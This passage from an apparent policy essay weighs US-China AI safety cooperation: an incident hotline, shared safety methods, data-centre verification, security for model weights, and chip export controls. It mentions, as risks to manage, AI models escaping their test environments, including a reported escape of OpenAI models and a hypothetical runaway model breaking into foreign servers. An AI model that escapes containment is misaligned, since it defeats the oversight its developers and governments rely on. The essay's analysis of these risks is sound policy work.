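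| Protection of model weights | Criminals cannot steal dangerous models | China cannot steal the American lead | Mostly expense |
| Domestic safety rules | Fewer American accidents, more credibility | Fewer American accidents | Slower American development |

### A hotline and a definition

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a crisis line shortly after the Geneva talks. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested it. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent wanted each side to report AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events.

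Earlier hotlines have a poor record. The two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, and the governments added a line for cybercrime in 2016, but according to War on the Rocks, such links have generally not worked as Washington expected when tensions rose. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The military link also takes 48 hours' notice to set up, so it is useless against a fast-moving cyberattack.

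Karson and Koh, who are preparing a longer study for the policy institute IAPS, would therefore have civilians run the new channel and use it regularly between emergencies. They would reserve it for shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals, and handle attacks by one state on the other through other channels. The two kinds of incident may be hard to tell apart in the first few hours, which is a good reason to have a hotline. For example, Chinese officials could mistake a runaway American model that broke into Chinese servers for an American intelligence operation.

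Supporters of cooperation with China accept that it might demand concessions for taking part, and think the best safeguard against such demands is for both governments to see the risk in much the same way. If China is not serious, that safeguard disappears, but Washington could refuse the demands and would have lost little more than some officials' time. A worse outcome would be for American officials to treat the absence of Chinese calls on a hotline as proof that nothing had gone wrong in China.

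The two countries also need to agree on what to report through the channel. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A strict reading of this definition might exclude both the escape of OpenAI's models in July and the Kimi-K3 test in August, although each country could have learned a lot from the other's failure. The regular exchanges between emergencies would be a better place to discuss such cases.

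Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, cites a 2015 agreement as an example of wording to avoid. The United States and China promised not to support trade-secret theft "with the intent of" helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the promise. A definition based on observable events, such as a model leaving its test environment, would be easier to apply. In mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

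### Safety methods that rivals can exchange

Matt Sheehan's July 2026 proposal, "AI safety in parallel," requires less of China than most plans for cooperation do. The United States and China would each reduce the risks of their own AI because each thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. They would also tell each other about new threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough.

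He would judge each exchange by how much it adds to safety and how much to capability. Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and some safety methods have turned out to improve capability a great deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance.

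Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, set out four dangers of working with a rival. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then consider four kinds of work:

- **Verification:** Researchers develop ways to confirm claims about AI systems and data centres. Most of this reveals little about how to build better models.
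- **Protocols:** Governments write down practices that both sides already know, such as how to report incidents. This should reveal almost nothing, though countries sometimes bend technical standards to suit their own industries.
- **Infrastructure:** The two sides share computing power or software for safety research. A rival could use the same resources to build more capable AI.
- **Evaluations:** They test models together for dangerous abilities. Tests that involve weapons can expose security secrets.

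They judge verification and protocols easier than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not rule out cooperation on any of the four.

The experts Kimmel polled had somewhat different priorities. He asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate 12 topics for value and chance of progress. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, controls on models' biological abilities, and threats from non-state groups. The sample is tiny and came from his own contacts and their referrals.

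Some of these politically promising topics are also among the hardest to discuss without leaking sensitive information. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen has to specify what dangerous help looks like. If the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would move the conversation to broad approaches to testing. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that American officials work closely with AI developers, who know which details would give away trade secrets, while keeping in mind that the companies have interests of their own.

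Americans could also learn something about China's beliefs from talks. Sheehan says that dialogue often reveals whether officials have thought hard about a risk or are only repeating talking points, though he adds that understanding a danger does not guarantee action. Former officials cited by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argue that the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight would be most valuable if China were not serious. Chinese officials would learn about American weaknesses too, so each side has to decide beforehand what it will not discuss.

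### The nuclear lock as a precedent

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing them benefited Americans whether or not the Soviet government could be trusted, because even a Soviet leader planning for war would have wanted to stop a rogue officer from starting one.

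Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a less encouraging lesson from Jeffrey Ding's study of later attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. More complex technologies required close technical cooperation and much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

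AI safety methods are mostly of this harder kind. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. No one has yet invented an equivalent of the lock that works on every AI model. The precedent is strongest for simple things, such as a format for reporting incidents or a rule about who may approve a risky test.

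*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) credits American cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and look after its nuclear materials better. Hecker spent many years in the American weapons complex and writes partly from personal experience. He also says that China is moving towards near-parity in nuclear weapons, and he rejects the common American belief that this progress came mainly from theft. If he is right, cooperation made China's nuclear industry safer without making the country less of a rival.

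His history also shows how easily civilian and military science mix. In January 1979 Harold Agnew, who then ran or had recently run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had dinner with a Chinese physicist without knowing that the man had led experiments for China's bomb. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and brought home rock samples that American scientists wanted for their seismic work. Through these contacts, both countries learned things the other might have preferred to keep secret.

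### Checking what a data centre is doing

Neither government is likely to limit the training of AI models unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Verification researchers want an inspector to be able to confirm a narrow claim without seeing the model or the data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives examples of such claims. An owner might claim that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones, or that a training run uses code and data that both sides have approved.

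The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes several ways to check whether a data centre's owner is keeping an agreement. Meters could record the data centre's power use, which helps show what kind of work it is doing. Secure parts inside the chips could verify how the owner uses them. A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had complied, and then erase its memory.

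Inspectors could also have a random sample of the data centre's jobs rerun and compare the results with what the owner declared. A small sample can be enough. If 1 per cent of jobs broke the agreement and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation.

A sample cannot include jobs from a data centre that its owner has kept secret. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records to track where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips. The agencies could do this without China's consent, and the information would be useful even if no agreement followed.

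Joint research carries more risk than research at home. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a flaw in the verification system and use it later to fake compliance, or that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security. They suggest developing the tools in the open and offering large rewards for finding flaws. Another solution comes from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

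Verification technology is far from ready. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it, and calls even that count optimistic. Amodo is testing a system for re-running jobs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry, a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught, and eventually a complete data centre that outsiders can verify. Until something like this works, a Chinese government that wanted mutual limits would have trouble proving it was keeping them.

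### Security and rules at home

Some of the safest policies don't require China to reciprocate. State hackers can already steal model weights from American companies, so IFP wants the government to write security guidelines and build a heavily protected data centre. RAND estimates that a trial version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. The data centre would also make it harder for a model to escape during testing.

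Better security for model weights makes it easier for American companies to be cautious. If a Chinese agency could steal the best American model, the US could lose a lead of several months at once, and American companies would have less reason to use any of that lead for safety work. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could even work together on general standards for protecting weights without revealing their own defences. Such standards would do little for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but more for those that DeepSeek and MiniMax have begun to withhold.

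IFP also asks Congress to make companies report incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose how they manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. It would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. An AI accident in the United States would hurt Americans whatever Beijing believed about the risks. Incident reports would also make the hotline more useful, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident it does not know about.

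Rules strict enough to stop American research while China's continued would fail the test, because they would amount to the pause that is worth only 1 when China is not serious. IFP tries to avoid this by limiting only the most dangerous automated research, and only after it crosses agreed thresholds. Companies would then move staff and chips into safety work or new applications. Nobody has set the thresholds yet, so it is hard to say how much the limits would slow America down.

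Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's registration and testing of models, which he says did not dramatically slow innovation, but he would not copy its controls on speech. Much of China's testing so far has checked compliance with those controls, so it is weaker evidence of how much testing for catastrophic risks would slow innovation.

### Export controls and dialogue

Limits on chip sales are harder to judge because they may help in one case and do harm in the other. IFP says that America and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American developers have only about 10 times as much to use. It blames the smaller lead on approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House has said that Moonshot used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

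IFP estimates that tighter controls, combined with measures against copying American models, could in the best case extend America's lead from about eight months to more than two years. The longer lead would give American companies time for safety work and, IFP argues, give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

Others think the controls undermine the negotiations. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach to China could upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety. A Chinese commentator quoted by AI Safety in China warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials who believe this will treat a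 safety proposal as another form of containment, even if they also fear losing control of AI.

The September talks give some support to the view that the two policies can coexist. Stanciuc reports that the American side kept chip controls out of the talks, although Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen them. China agreed to the incident channel anyway. But the channel restricts nobody, so it does not show that China would accept limits on training while the controls remained.

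Supporters of the controls also disagree about how to use them. Controls give Washington bargaining power only if it might relax them in return for something. Sheehan opposes relaxing them in return for Chinese safety work, because he thinks people who do that work only as a concession will do it badly. He would walk away if looser controls were all China wanted. He is probably right about research and testing, which depend on effort that outsiders cannot see. But inspectors could check a cap on computing power even if China were unenthusiastic about it. It might therefore be worth relaxing the controls in the future in return for verified limits, but not now in return for promises.

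Tight chip export controls slow a rival and its army if China is not serious about AI risk, and give American safety work more time if it is, though in that case they also make Chinese officials more suspicious. Washington could reduce that suspicion without selling China more chips by defending the controls on military grounds and keeping them out of its safety proposals. Dario Amodei's September essay combined the controls with safety proposals, and Beijing responded to it as an attack.

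### Who would do the work

Even two willing governments would struggle to carry out these plans. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the officials who can give orders are not the ones who understand advanced models.

Among US agencies, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more influence within the government and considerable AI expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent leads those talks with a small staff from the Treasury, which has traditionally had little to do with AI.

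Beijing has similar problems. The Foreign Ministry can discuss principles but cannot direct the internet regulator, the planning agency or the army. CnAISDA's experts have no power over companies, and Washington has blacklisted one of CnAISDA's members, which would complicate that member's role in any talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, oversees finance and trade. Asia Society suggests that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, may matter more because he sits above the internet regulator and can bring its warnings to the top leadership.

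Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran them, rather than agencies with technical skill and power over frontier models. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry with its internet regulator, so that each side has both diplomats and people who understand the models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

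These obstacles lower the value of cooperation even if China is serious. If they cut that value from 7 to 4, the largest regret from cooperating would rise from 1 to 4, still less than from racing or pausing alone. The obstacles would hinder the hotline and the technical exchanges most. American agencies could still develop verification tools, protect model weights and write safety rules without waiting for Beijing to choose a negotiator.
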